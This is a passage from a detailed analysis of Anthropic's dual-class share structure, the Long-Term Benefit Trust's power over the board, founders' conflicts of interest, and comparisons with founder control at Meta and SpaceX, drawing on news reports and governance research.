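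The Class F share has no time limit, the lawyer in Legal 500 notes, whereas some companies set a date on which their founders' extra votes expire. The share ends when too few founders remain. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause", The Straits Times reports. The rule on sales keeps the founders' votes at least partly tied to their financial stake. It presumably does not count gifts to charity as sales, or founders could lose their places by keeping their pledge.

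The share starts to expire once two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. The exact trigger is apparently 90 consecutive days with fewer than three eligible founders, followed by a 450-day transition. A founder who has left or sold too much would not be eligible, and five of the seven would have to become ineligible before the process began. The mention of successors suggests that other people may be able to replace some of them. If so, the share could outlast the founders whose special qualities are the reason for it.

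The long transition would leave time for at least one annual meeting and for investors to get used to the change. The general vote would then pass to the Class A shareholders, but the Trust would still elect a majority of the board. Anthropic would also divide the directors into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms.

Staggered terms were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. KSL.com reports that large American companies have mostly abandoned them this century because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long warned that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian or criminal hands, which gives it a better reason than most companies to slow a takeover. But shareholders would also need longer to replace a bad director. If the three seats in the general vote were spread evenly across the groups, an investor with most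 of the votes would need three annual elections to fill them all.

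## Founders bound by the trust: conflicts of interest and who can overrule whom

Anthropic's seven founders can outvote every other shareholder, but the Trust elects most of the directors who supervise them. The founders also run the company, and two of them sit on its board. The Trust can restrain them only while it keeps its present powers. Before the listing, a large majority of shareholders could override the Trust by changing or ending it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule it.

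### Seven founders and five positions

| Position | Who holds it | Duty or interest | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executive | All seven | Must serve the company and its public benefit; has a job to lose | The board, for the chief executive; usually the chief executive or the board, for the rest |
| Director | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Care, loyalty and the duty to balance profit with the mission | The general shareholder vote, which the founders control |
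| Member of Founder LLC | All seven | One vote each on how to use the 50.1%; few legal duties | The founder by quitting, or the others by removing the founder for cause |
| Large shareholder | All seven | A higher share price | The founder, by selling stock or giving it away |
| Person whom the trustees consult about new trustees | Both Amodeis | An interest in trustees who are easy to work with | Nobody, while they remain directors |

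Each founder kept an estimated $21 billion of Anthropic stock after the offering. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, or about $89 a share at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing. At that price, each founder sold about $300 million of stock in the offering, only 1.4% of their holding. If a delayed release took 1% off the share price, each would lose more than $200 million on paper.

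As directors, the Amodeis have legal duties of care and loyalty. The duty to balance profit with the mission covers executives as well as directors, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The founders are much freer when they vote the Class F share, because shareholders can generally vote in their own interest. Delaware courts impose some duties on controlling shareholders, but mostly in deals where the controller gains at the company's expense. Four founders who voted down a shareholder proposal on safety would therefore probably not be breaking the law.

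Other commitments are only promises. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they can choose when and to whom, except for stock they have already handed over. That includes 4.6 million shares, about 2% of Dario Amodei's total, which donor-advised funds own and he still votes. Anthropic can also change its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it did in February 2026. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will do this even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The board could order managers to keep any of these promises, and the directors could dismiss a founder who then broke one.

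### The override before the listing

Morley and colleagues described the shareholders' power over the Trust as a failsafe against the trustees. A supermajority of shareholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. The lower threshold in the early years would let Anthropic correct the experiment if it was going wrong, and the higher one would provide the firmer commitment it would need once its technology was more powerful.

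*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, drew a bleaker conclusion from the same provision. If shareholders could rewrite the Trust without its consent, it had power over the board only as long as they tolerated it. Anthropic had not published the size of the majority needed to make such changes, so a few large investors might have been enough. The essay also noted that Morley and colleagues listed the company and its shareholders as able to enforce the trust agreement, but did not mention the trustees. Its author admitted not knowing what this meant.

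The "maybe" was justified, because a power that others can revoke only with great difficulty is still worth having, and nobody outside the company knew how difficult it was. The same critic then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that a change to the Trust needed a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". According to Longterm Wiki's automated check of the post, the later, stricter version of this threshold required either 85% of the voting power or a combination of votes that included 75% of the founders' voting stock. The critic was slightly reassured to find nothing worse, but kept the original concerns.

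These figures suggest that investors could not have abolished the Trust by themselves. At the listing the founders held about 22% of the Class A stock. If their share of the vote was similar before it, everyone else together had about 78%, short of the 85% required. The alternative route required most of the founders to agree. Their holdings are almost equal, so five of the seven would have had about 72% of the founders' stock and would have needed a sixth, assuming that the charter counted the same seven people. The 2024 essay raised concerns about investors, but the founders already had a veto over ending the Trust.

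Longterm Wiki dates the Trust's right to its last board seat to November 2024, a year before the higher threshold took effect. The date is plausible under the charter's $6 billion fundraising condition, because TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in 2024 that the company had raised $7 billion in the past year. If the date is right, the Trust waited about 17 months to use its right, since Narasimhan did not join the board until April 2026.

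Investors wanted some protection from the Trust. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. That was fairly safe to say at the time, because Kreps, the first director the Trust is known to have elected, did not join the board until six months later. The Trust now controls four of the seven seats, so its directors could dismiss a chief executive much as OpenAI's board did, and Israel's assurance would depend largely on the override.

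Fortune (2026) reports that a paper by Fried and Reiter, who criticize OpenAI's structure, calls Anthropic the better model because a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust's arrangement. Their praise predates the listing, however, and concerns a power held by investors.

### Founders and employees together

Mowshowitz claims that under the present rules the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes only on what Anthropic's prospectus calls "certain limited matters". A month before that filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to let employees break ties on some corporate issues. That report is consistent with Mowshowitz's claim if one of those issues is a disagreement between the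 founders and the Trust.

Neither account gives the vote required. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, mentions that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but also gives no figures. The 85% threshold comes from the old charter and may no longer apply.

The voting rules could make the override either a remote possibility or a practical threat. If Class E stock votes separately, employees have a veto, and under a hypothetical two-thirds requirement, just over a third of their votes could save the Trust. If their votes are pooled with those of the Class F share, the founders might need only a few employee votes. The number of founders who must agree also matters. Libnanews reports that Founder LLC needs more than a bare majority for some decisions. If ending the Trust is not one of them, four founders are enough on their side, compared with the six needed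 under the old charter's route that counted founders' stock.

The board could be another obstacle. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the Trust's four directors could refuse to propose abolishing their own seats. To be useful in a serious dispute, the override would have to avoid this step, perhaps by transferring the Class T share to a new holder. The name of the old Transfer Approval Threshold suggests a mechanism like this. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the share ends up with someone with no commitment to its mission. KSL.com reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions in that case, and the company says it made such plans to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

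Whoever decides which employees receive Class E stock, and how much, can affect the result. In a Delaware company, the board normally decides when to issue stock that the charter has authorised. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, the Trust's directors could therefore stop a sudden issue of Class E shares to the founders' supporters. But managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, and the founders are the senior managers. Over several years they will have chosen most of the people who hold the stock, even if the board approves every share.

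It is hard to predict how independent the employees would be. They depend on the founders for their jobs, and many own stock that could lose value in a public fight. But many people join Anthropic because they care about AI safety, and some would presumably side with the Trust if they thought the founders were being reckless. At OpenAI, loyalty, financial interest and anger at the board all gave employees reason to revolt, but a dispute over a dangerous model might divide Anthropic's staff much more evenly.

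### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Only the company and groups of long-standing shareholders are known to have the right to sue over the trust agreement. The founders have an interest in both, because they manage the company and together own about a tenth of its shares, so they might qualify as a shareholder group themselves. The agreement's text was still unpublished when loops wrote in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how much stock a group must hold to sue, or for how long.

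The trustees have few legal remedies of their own. They could presumably sue if Anthropic broke a contract with them, for example by withholding information they were entitled to. But the Trust probably could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Such a suit requires $2 million in stock, and the Trust's single share, which has no economic rights, would hardly meet that threshold. An ordinary investor with that much Class A stock could sue.

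### Three disputes

The table assumes that the board has seven members with one vote each and chooses the chief executive.

| Dispute | Who wins | How fast | What could reverse or prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust's directors want to replace the chief executive | The directors, if all four are in office and agree | Days | An empty seat, one dissenting director, or the override |
| The founders want to release a model that those directors oppose | The founders until the board votes, then the directors if they have four votes | Hours or days | An empty seat, or a release before the board knows enough to object |
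| The trustees want to remove a director the founders support | The trustees for a director they elect; the founders for one of the other three | As soon as the trustees agree | Possibly the nominating committee, for the Trust's fourth seat |

In the first dispute, the four directors need to hold a meeting, because the Amodeis would not sign a unanimous written consent. The founders cannot use the Class F share to remove the four without cause, but they might try to amend the bylaws. Shareholders of a Delaware company can do this, and bylaws can set out how the company chooses its chief executive. Anthropic's charter may prevent this, for instance by requiring a larger majority than the founders' combined 61%. If it does not, the 50.1% vote could have more influence over the choice of a chief executive than it appears to.

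The directors' victory might not last long either. If the employees supported Dario Amodei, the founders could ask them to help overrule the Trust. How long this would take depends on the notice and voting rules, but OpenAI's staff organised in only a few days. They had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees could vote as well as resign, so the four directors would need their support even more than OpenAI's board did.

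If one of the Trust's seats is empty, as Kreps's was for months in 2026, its remaining directors cannot dismiss Amodei on their own. Three directors are not a quorum of a seven-seat board, so the founders' side could block a dismissal by staying away. If all six directors attended, the vote could tie at three to three, and Amodei would keep his job.

The second dispute favours the founders because they control the release process. Managers can release a model without first asking shareholders or trustees, unless company policy or the board requires approval. The Class F share is irrelevant here. The Trust's four directors can order the managers to wait, but only if they learn of the release and understand the risk in time. An empty seat among the four gives the founders a further advantage. If the company kept the September charter's tie rule after the listing, Amodei could use his deciding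 vote to defeat an attempt to stop a release, since he would have no more personal interest in the release than the other directors who own stock.

If the four directors opposed a release, they could dismiss the chief executive. That is a severe penalty for one disagreement, and directors who are not AI researchers may hesitate to impose it when he tells them the model is safe. The company can cut off access to a released model within minutes, but that does not undo any harm the model has already done.

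The third dispute looks easiest for the Trust, which can remove Hastings, Narasimhan or Liddell without asking the founders, provided that none of them holds a seat with special conditions. It cannot remove Dario or Daniela Amodei. But removing one of its own directors leaves the Trust with three votes on the board until it finds a replacement, and the search for Kreps's successor had taken more than four months by early October. Trustees who wanted to stop a release might lose the vote if they removed a director who was too friendly with the founders, so they would do better to have a replacement ready first.

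### The nominating committee and the Amodeis

A nominating committee usually recommends candidates for the board. At most listed American companies it consists of independent directors, so that managers do not choose their own supervisors. Anthropic could put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee only because the Trust's power over the board exempts the company from Nasdaq's rule.

How serious this is depends on what the committee can do. If it only recommends people for the three seats in the general vote, the president's place on it gives the founders little extra power, because they decide who fills those seats anyway. If HeadTopics's account of the filings is right, the matter is much more serious, because the Trust would need the committee's consent to fill or empty its fourth seat, and the president could help decide whether the Trust had enough votes to dismiss her brother. HeadTopics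 is a weak source, so this is only a possibility. But Anthropic could remove the doubt by keeping executives out of any decision about the Trust's seats. It would lose very little by doing so, because the three directors the Trust has already appointed could make up the committee.

The trustees have ordinary reasons to want her involved, but they could consult her without her having a vote. She has been president for years and knows what the company needs from a director. The trustees also have to work with the founders, and an early objection may be better than a public quarrel later.

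Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, and they hold two of the three board seats that the founders control and two of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Nothing shows that they vote as a pair, but most people would find it hard to vote to dismiss a brother, and a company should not have to rely on a director doing so. Daniela, the company's president, also reports to Dario while chairing the board that supervises him. A chair who was not related to him and did not work for him would be better placed to call a board meeting about his future. Hastings, the lead independent director, may be able to call one if the bylaws allow it.

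Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky had earlier created a conflict of interest on OpenAI's board, but that conflict was between two competing companies. A family tie inside a single company is legal and common, particularly where founders are in control. But it leaves fewer people on the founders' side who are likely to oppose the chief executive, and the Trust's directors would need one of them whenever they were one vote short.

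The other founders have ties of their own. The Straits Times describes a close-knit group, some of whom have known one another for more than ten years. Anthropic tells investors that its culture is "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". People who trust each other may find it easier to point out a colleague's mistakes, but they may also be slow to believe that the colleague has made any.

### Gifts to charities that trustees lead

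The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock could be worth about $120 billion at the expected valuation, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about $75 billion more. According to Lichtenberg, Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, and think tanks often depend on grants. So at least two of the four trustees lead organisations that might ask for some of this money.

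Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. This is true in that they own no stock. But someone who runs a charity may want a large gift to it more than a payment to himself, and there is nothing improper in hoping for one. A trustee who hopes for such a gift from the founders has a reason to avoid offending them and to welcome a higher share price. This incentive is not evidence that Shah or Fontaine has acted on it. They may also be unusually well suited to resist it, since people who have spent their careers in public service have often turned down better-paid work.

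The founders and the fund could promise not to give to any trustee's employer during the trustee's term and for a few years afterwards. But some of these employers do valuable work, and a health charity could lose tens of millions of dollars because its chief executive had agreed to serve on the Trust. Good candidates might therefore refuse to serve. Under a weaker rule, the founders would disclose such gifts, and the trustee would step aside from decisions about directors in conflict with the founders. Either rule would be better than leaving the matter to individual conscience.

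Giving the stock away will barely reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg reports that each founder can keep a say over the Class F share after giving away 98% of their stock. If all seven did so, they would own about 34 million shares, or 0.2% of the company, but still have 50.1% of the general vote. They would have little personal wealth at stake in a release. This might make them better stewards, because they would gain less from rushing, or worse ones, because they would lose less from a disaster. They would probably still want a high share price to benefit the charities they had promised the money to.

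### Mutual checks, or a check the founders can remove

The best argument for the structure is that nobody, including the trustees, should have unlimited power over a company like this. The trustees choose their own successors, own no stock and answer to no voters. If they appointed careless or fanatical directors, someone would need to stop them. The founders know the company well, and if Mowshowitz is right that they need the employees, they cannot overrule the Trust by themselves. The Trust's directors can also dismiss the chief executive without asking the founders. UA.News reports that Anthropic warns investors that the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have interests that differ from those of other shareholders. On this view, it is safer to let these groups obstruct one another than to let any of them always win.

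The objection is that the founders are the people the Trust most needs to check. A chief executive who can campaign to abolish the Trust is less accountable than the number of directors it appoints suggests, and the voters would be his own staff. The trustees know this when they choose directors, so the override could influence their choices even if the founders never used it. Outside shareholders may have interests that conflict with the mission, but they do not work for the founders. They seem to have lost the role they had under the old rules.

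The effect of the override depends on how often employees would agree with the founders. If the staff were divided, the founders might not get the votes, and the Trust's directors would prevail, as defenders of the structure hope. If nearly all the staff supported the founders, the Trust's directors would be in serious trouble even without an override, because the staff could leave. OpenAI's directors lost this way. The override may therefore change fewer results than its critics fear.

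An employee who votes Class E stock risks almost nothing, while one who threatens to resign risks a salary and unvested stock, and has to believe that another job is waiting. The result of a vote would also last longer. OpenAI's staff got one chief executive reinstated and several directors replaced, but the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the board. At Anthropic, the same number of angry people could perhaps permanently end the Trust's right to appoint directors after a dispute about a single decision. A waiting period of several months, with a second vote at the end, would give people time to calm down and still let the company remove bad trustees.

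Lichtenberg notes that the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so it would remain after the founders leave. If the override depends on the Class F share and ends with it, nobody could overrule the trustees, who choose their own successors. If the override passes to the Class A shareholders instead, investors whose influence the founders wanted to limit could get the power to abolish the Trust.

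## Meta and SpaceX: independent directors under a controlling founder

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, one founder in each case has enough votes to elect the whole board. Anthropic's founders, by comparison, control three of its seven board seats. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a trust or foundation that can appoint directors. Any check on the founder has to come from directors he can replace, from the courts, or from people who can refuse to work for him or give him money.

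| | Meta | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling founder | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk |
| Founder's share of the vote | 60.6% | 85.1% |
| Founder's share of the equity | 13.4% | About 42% |
| Supervoting stock | Class B, ten votes a share | Class B, ten votes a share |
| State of incorporation | Delaware | Texas |
| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive | Normally the board | Class B shareholders, so in effect Musk |
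| Smallest holding for a derivative suit | None | 3% of the shares |

Zuckerberg's figures come from CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Musk's share of the vote comes from investingLive (2026), which took it from the prospectus that SpaceX filed in May. His share of the equity comes from To Vima, which put his share of the vote slightly lower, at 83.8%.

### Meta's board and its voters

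Meta nominated 12 directors in 2026 and designated all but Zuckerberg as independent, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Several of the 11, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, John Elkann of Ferrari and Drew Houston of Dropbox, run well-known companies and have little need for the director's fee. But Houston and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash, control their own companies through supervoting stock and may see nothing unusual in Zuckerberg's position. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay and board nominations, was finance chief of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation until 2019. The Nasdaq independence test does not exclude her for this because it mainly covers recent ties to the company.

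At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a shareholder proposal for the board to work towards one vote per share got 26.5% of the vote. Its supporting statement, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, blamed Zuckerberg's control for "a pattern of governance failures". In *Meta AGM Results* (2026), the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov recalculated the meeting's results without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming that Zuckerberg had backed every director and opposed every proposal.

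| Question | Official vote in favour | In favour without Zuckerberg's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| An annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Oversight of how Meta uses data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Child safety and executives' pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
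| Re-elect Peggy Alford | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Re-elect John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% |

Elkann had attended only about 70% of the previous year's meetings. Most outside votes went against him, and he kept his seat.

The same figures weaken the idea that equal voting would make Meta safer. Without Zuckerberg's votes, the three proposals to give shareholders more power or information would have passed, but every proposal about the effects of Meta's products would still have failed. Some investors may care about child safety but have disliked the child-safety proposal because it concerned executives' pay. Still, nearly nine in ten outside votes went against it, less than three months before Meta agreed to its child-safety settlement of up to $18 billion. Equal voting would have made Zuckerberg answer to these investors, who do not necessarily want what the public wants.

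### Non-voting stock and a founder's tax bill

In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they owned. It planned to sell more Class C stock later to pay for data centres and chips. Rijo reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (2026) that the company's forecasts showed it might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg had told the directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

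Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want the new stock. Californians were due to vote in November on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets that could cost him about $12 billion. Most of his wealth is in Meta stock, and a Class B share loses nine of its ten votes when he sells it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026), he considered leaving the state and told the board in September that he planned to put his Palo Alto home up for sale.

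If each existing share comes with one non-voting Class C share, Zuckerberg can eventually sell half the value of his stake and keep all his votes. In August he had asked for 20 Class C shares for each existing share, plus a pay package, according to a shareholder complaint that Dina describes in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026). With 20, he could have sold about 95% of his stake and still controlled the company.

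A special committee of three directors, Xu, Robert Kimmitt and Charlie Songhurst, negotiated for the company. It called Zuckerberg's request for 20 shares "excessive". After eight months and 33 meetings, it had reduced this to one, with further Class C dividends only if Meta's share price reached very high targets. He could sell a fifth of his new shares immediately, while the rest came with restrictions. The committee also proposed that his Class B shares convert to ordinary shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake. CNA reports that he refused, and the final plan had no such terms.

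Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, then approved the plan in writing. Meta told the other shareholders in a notice, its *Schedule 14C* (2026), that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to do anything.

His majority was not in immediate danger. The complaint values the fifth that he could sell immediately at about $23.8 billion, which implies about $695 per existing Meta share. If the company sold $300 billion of ordinary one-vote stock at that price, his share of the vote would fall only from 60.6% to about 56%. If he also sold $12 billion of Class B stock to pay the tax, he would have about 55%. Years of further share sales and stock awards to employees could use up the margin, so his concern had some basis. But the committee was protecting a comfortable majority and did not get an end date for it in return.

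### The 2026 lawsuits

Two pension funds for steamfitters and two individual investors sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 27 October. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax applies to anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. They also say the committee was not independent of him, citing Xu's donation of at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. The donation suggests that Xu agreed with Zuckerberg about the tax, but it doesn't show that he depended on him.

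There were ten lawsuits by mid-November, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*. The lead plaintiffs include California's teachers' pension fund and PFA, a Danish pension company. Meta has promised not to issue Class C shares until after a trial that starts on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that this promise also delays a planned $60 billion share sale. Investors with a small fraction of Zuckerberg's votes have for now stopped a plan that he and his whole board wanted.

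Facebook, as Meta was then called, had already announced a similar plan in 2016. A lawsuit alleged that the board's committee "did not bargain hard", Fortune (2016) reported. Court filings showed that one committee member, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is still on Meta's board, had texted Zuckerberg advice while the committee was supposed to be negotiating against him. The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*.

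The new committee seems to have bargained harder than the old one, though the opening demand for 20 shares may make it look tougher than it was. The lawyer in Legal 500 expects Meta to do better in court than Cloudflare, which proposed the same device, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that a judge blocked Cloudflare's plan and then let the company seek an immediate appeal.

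### Delaware's 2025 law

Meta's directors also have more legal protection than they would have had two years earlier. Courts used to closely examine a deal between a Delaware company and its controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Since Senate Bill 21 became law in March 2025, either approval is enough for most such deals, and only a buyout that takes the company private needs both. A committee can therefore protect the founder's deal without a vote of the outside shareholders, and Meta did not hold one.

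The law also makes it harder to challenge the committee's members. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal that the director is not a party to. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the criteria to the director's ties to that shareholder. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with substantial, specific facts about a material interest or relationship. A shared outlook or gratitude for a board seat will probably not be enough. The plaintiffs could still win by showing that the committee acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

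SB 21's supporters wanted to stop companies from leaving Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* reports that Meta had said it might leave, and that the panel that drafted the bill's changes included former judges who now worked at law firms linked to Musk and Zuckerberg. An investor in Clearway Energy, a power company, argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to do justice between shareholders and directors. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the law in early 2026.

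There is a reasonable case for a presumption of this kind, because large companies make many deals with their main shareholders, and before 2025 almost any of these deals could lead to years of litigation over personal ties. But at Meta, the founder elects the board that decides who benefits from the presumption.

### SpaceX and Texas law

Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. The judge had found that several Tesla directors were not independent of Musk, including Antonio Gracias, an old friend whose investment firm had made a lot of money from Musk's companies. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

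Gracias was also a SpaceX director for more than a decade before its listing. So was Luke Nosek, who co-founded PayPal with Musk and whose fund put much of its money into SpaceX. Such directors know the business well and lose money if it fails. They also owe much of their fortune to Musk and presumably hope to invest in his next ventures.

Musk is harder to remove than Zuckerberg. Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could replace them and take his job back. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chair, and he owns 93.6% of that class, so the decision is his alone (Fortune, 2026).

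Texas law also allowed SpaceX to severely limit derivative suits, which Meta's shareholders have used. Under SpaceX's bylaws, only holders of at least 3% of the shares can bring one. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put the price of such a holding at roughly $37 billion. Fortune put it at $45 billion at the valuation expected before the listing, and wrote that probably only Musk, the likeliest defendant, owned enough to sue. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the balancing duty. A SpaceX shareholder who met the 3% rule would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

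Claims under federal securities law must go to arbitration, where shareholders cannot bring class actions. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Three Layer Cake* says that these claims go first to a Texas business court and only then to arbitration. Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must also solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power, which Cape Fear Advisors calls mathematically impossible for anyone but Musk. That seems too strong if soliciting only means asking, since a shareholder could ask Musk too, though he could still vote the proposal down alone.

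Large investors objected before the listing. The New York State and New York City comptrollers and CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, wrote to SpaceX on 13 May with six concerns, according to The Texas Lawbook. One was that Musk was chief executive, chief technology officer and chair while also leading several other companies. In June the Council of Institutional Investors, whose first policy, adopted in 1985, was one share, one vote, sent its own letter (CII, 2026).

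SpaceX still listed with the terms in place. National Law Review (2026) reports that the stock rose 67% above its offer price within three trading sessions, then fell more than 20%, partly because of a "governance backlash". The terms had been public since May, so they can hardly explain both the rise and the fall.

### Thinking Machines

A founder can also control a board by holding extra votes, without replacing any directors. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023, founded the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025. Press reports that year said that her vote on its board counted for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she would have five votes and could outvote them all. The other directors can still argue with her or resign. Her voting power also could not prevent two of her co-founders from returning to OpenAI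 in January 2026.

### What independent directors can still do

Independent directors under a controlling founder still have some power over deals in which the founder is the other party. Zuckerberg could not create Class C stock by himself, because the board had to propose the charter amendment. The board committee negotiating with him could have refused. He could then have replaced its members, but doing so during the negotiation would have given the shareholder plaintiffs a strong case.

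Setting the founder's pay gives directors a similar power, and the two boards have used it differently. Meta's board has held for years that Zuckerberg's stake gives him enough reason to work for the company's success, so it grants him no stock. SpaceX's board approved one billion performance shares for Musk in January 2026, when he already owned about 42% of the company. The conditions for receiving them include the colonisation of Mars. A month later SpaceX bought xAI, which Musk also controlled, at a valuation of about $250 billion. SpaceX's directors had to check that its other shareholders were not overpaying, but under Texas law and the 3% rule, a court is very unlikely ever to examine how well they did so.

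Directors can also insist on hearing about dangers. If they ignore clear warnings in bad faith, shareholders of a Delaware company can sue them for failed oversight. Meta's directors faced such a claim after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled almost at once. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying. For Meta, $190 million is a tiny sum. But Zuckerberg has now twice given something up and avoided the witness stand, so the prospect of testifying under oath may influence him more than any vote.

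Finally, a director can resign. An American listed company must disclose when a director leaves because of a disagreement over how the company is run, so a resignation can warn investors and regulators, but it also gives the founder an empty seat to fill. Zuckerberg kept control of Facebook after Kenneth Chenault, a former head of American Express, left its board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Chenault had left after disagreements with Zuckerberg over governance and political content.

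### Studies of boards and supervoting stock

Research on ordinary companies suggests that directors are less strict with a chief executive under whom they joined. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied large American companies from 1996 to 2010 and measured the fraction of each board that had joined after the chief executive took office. The average was a little under half. Where the fraction was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay was higher without being more closely linked to results. The fraction of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a far better predictor of how well a board supervised than the usual count of independent directors.

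Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and Musk has run SpaceX since 2002, so nearly every director of either company joined under the founder. Measured by the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, neither board has much independence from him. But few companies in the study had a founder with most of the votes, so its results may not apply exactly to Meta and SpaceX. The measure also assumes that new directors owe their seats to the chief executive, which is not always true. At Anthropic, for example, all the Trust's directors joined under Dario Amodei, but the Trust elects them.

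The main defence of founder control is that it protects projects that outsiders cannot judge. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that a founder may see value in a plan long before he can prove it to investors, and needs control to keep them from stopping him too early. Reusable rockets are a good example. Meta makes a similar argument in the company's filing, calling Zuckerberg's leadership "critical at this current inflection point". Meta's share price has risen more than 1,700% since its listing in 2012. But control protects bad long-term projects equally well, and Meta's virtual-reality division has lost more than $60 billion since 2020.

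Stock returns give the defence some support in the first years after listing. According to Lichtenberg, finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders who can demand extra votes probably have more promising companies to begin with, so the stock structure may not have caused the difference.

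The advantage seems to fade as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) matched companies that had supervoting stock with similar ones that did not. Those with supervoting stock were worth more at listing, but the premium disappeared within about six to nine years. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), by Robert Jackson, then a member of the American securities regulator, compared 71 supervoting companies whose extra votes had an expiry date with 86 whose votes did not. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without an expiry date were worth significantly less. Few of the 157 had been listed that long, and founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways. Still, both studies found that the value of supervoting companies declined over time, and a founder's judgement at 28 is weak evidence about his judgement at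 60. Meta has been listed for 14 years, and Zuckerberg has just refused even a limited expiry clause.

### Directors whom outside investors choose

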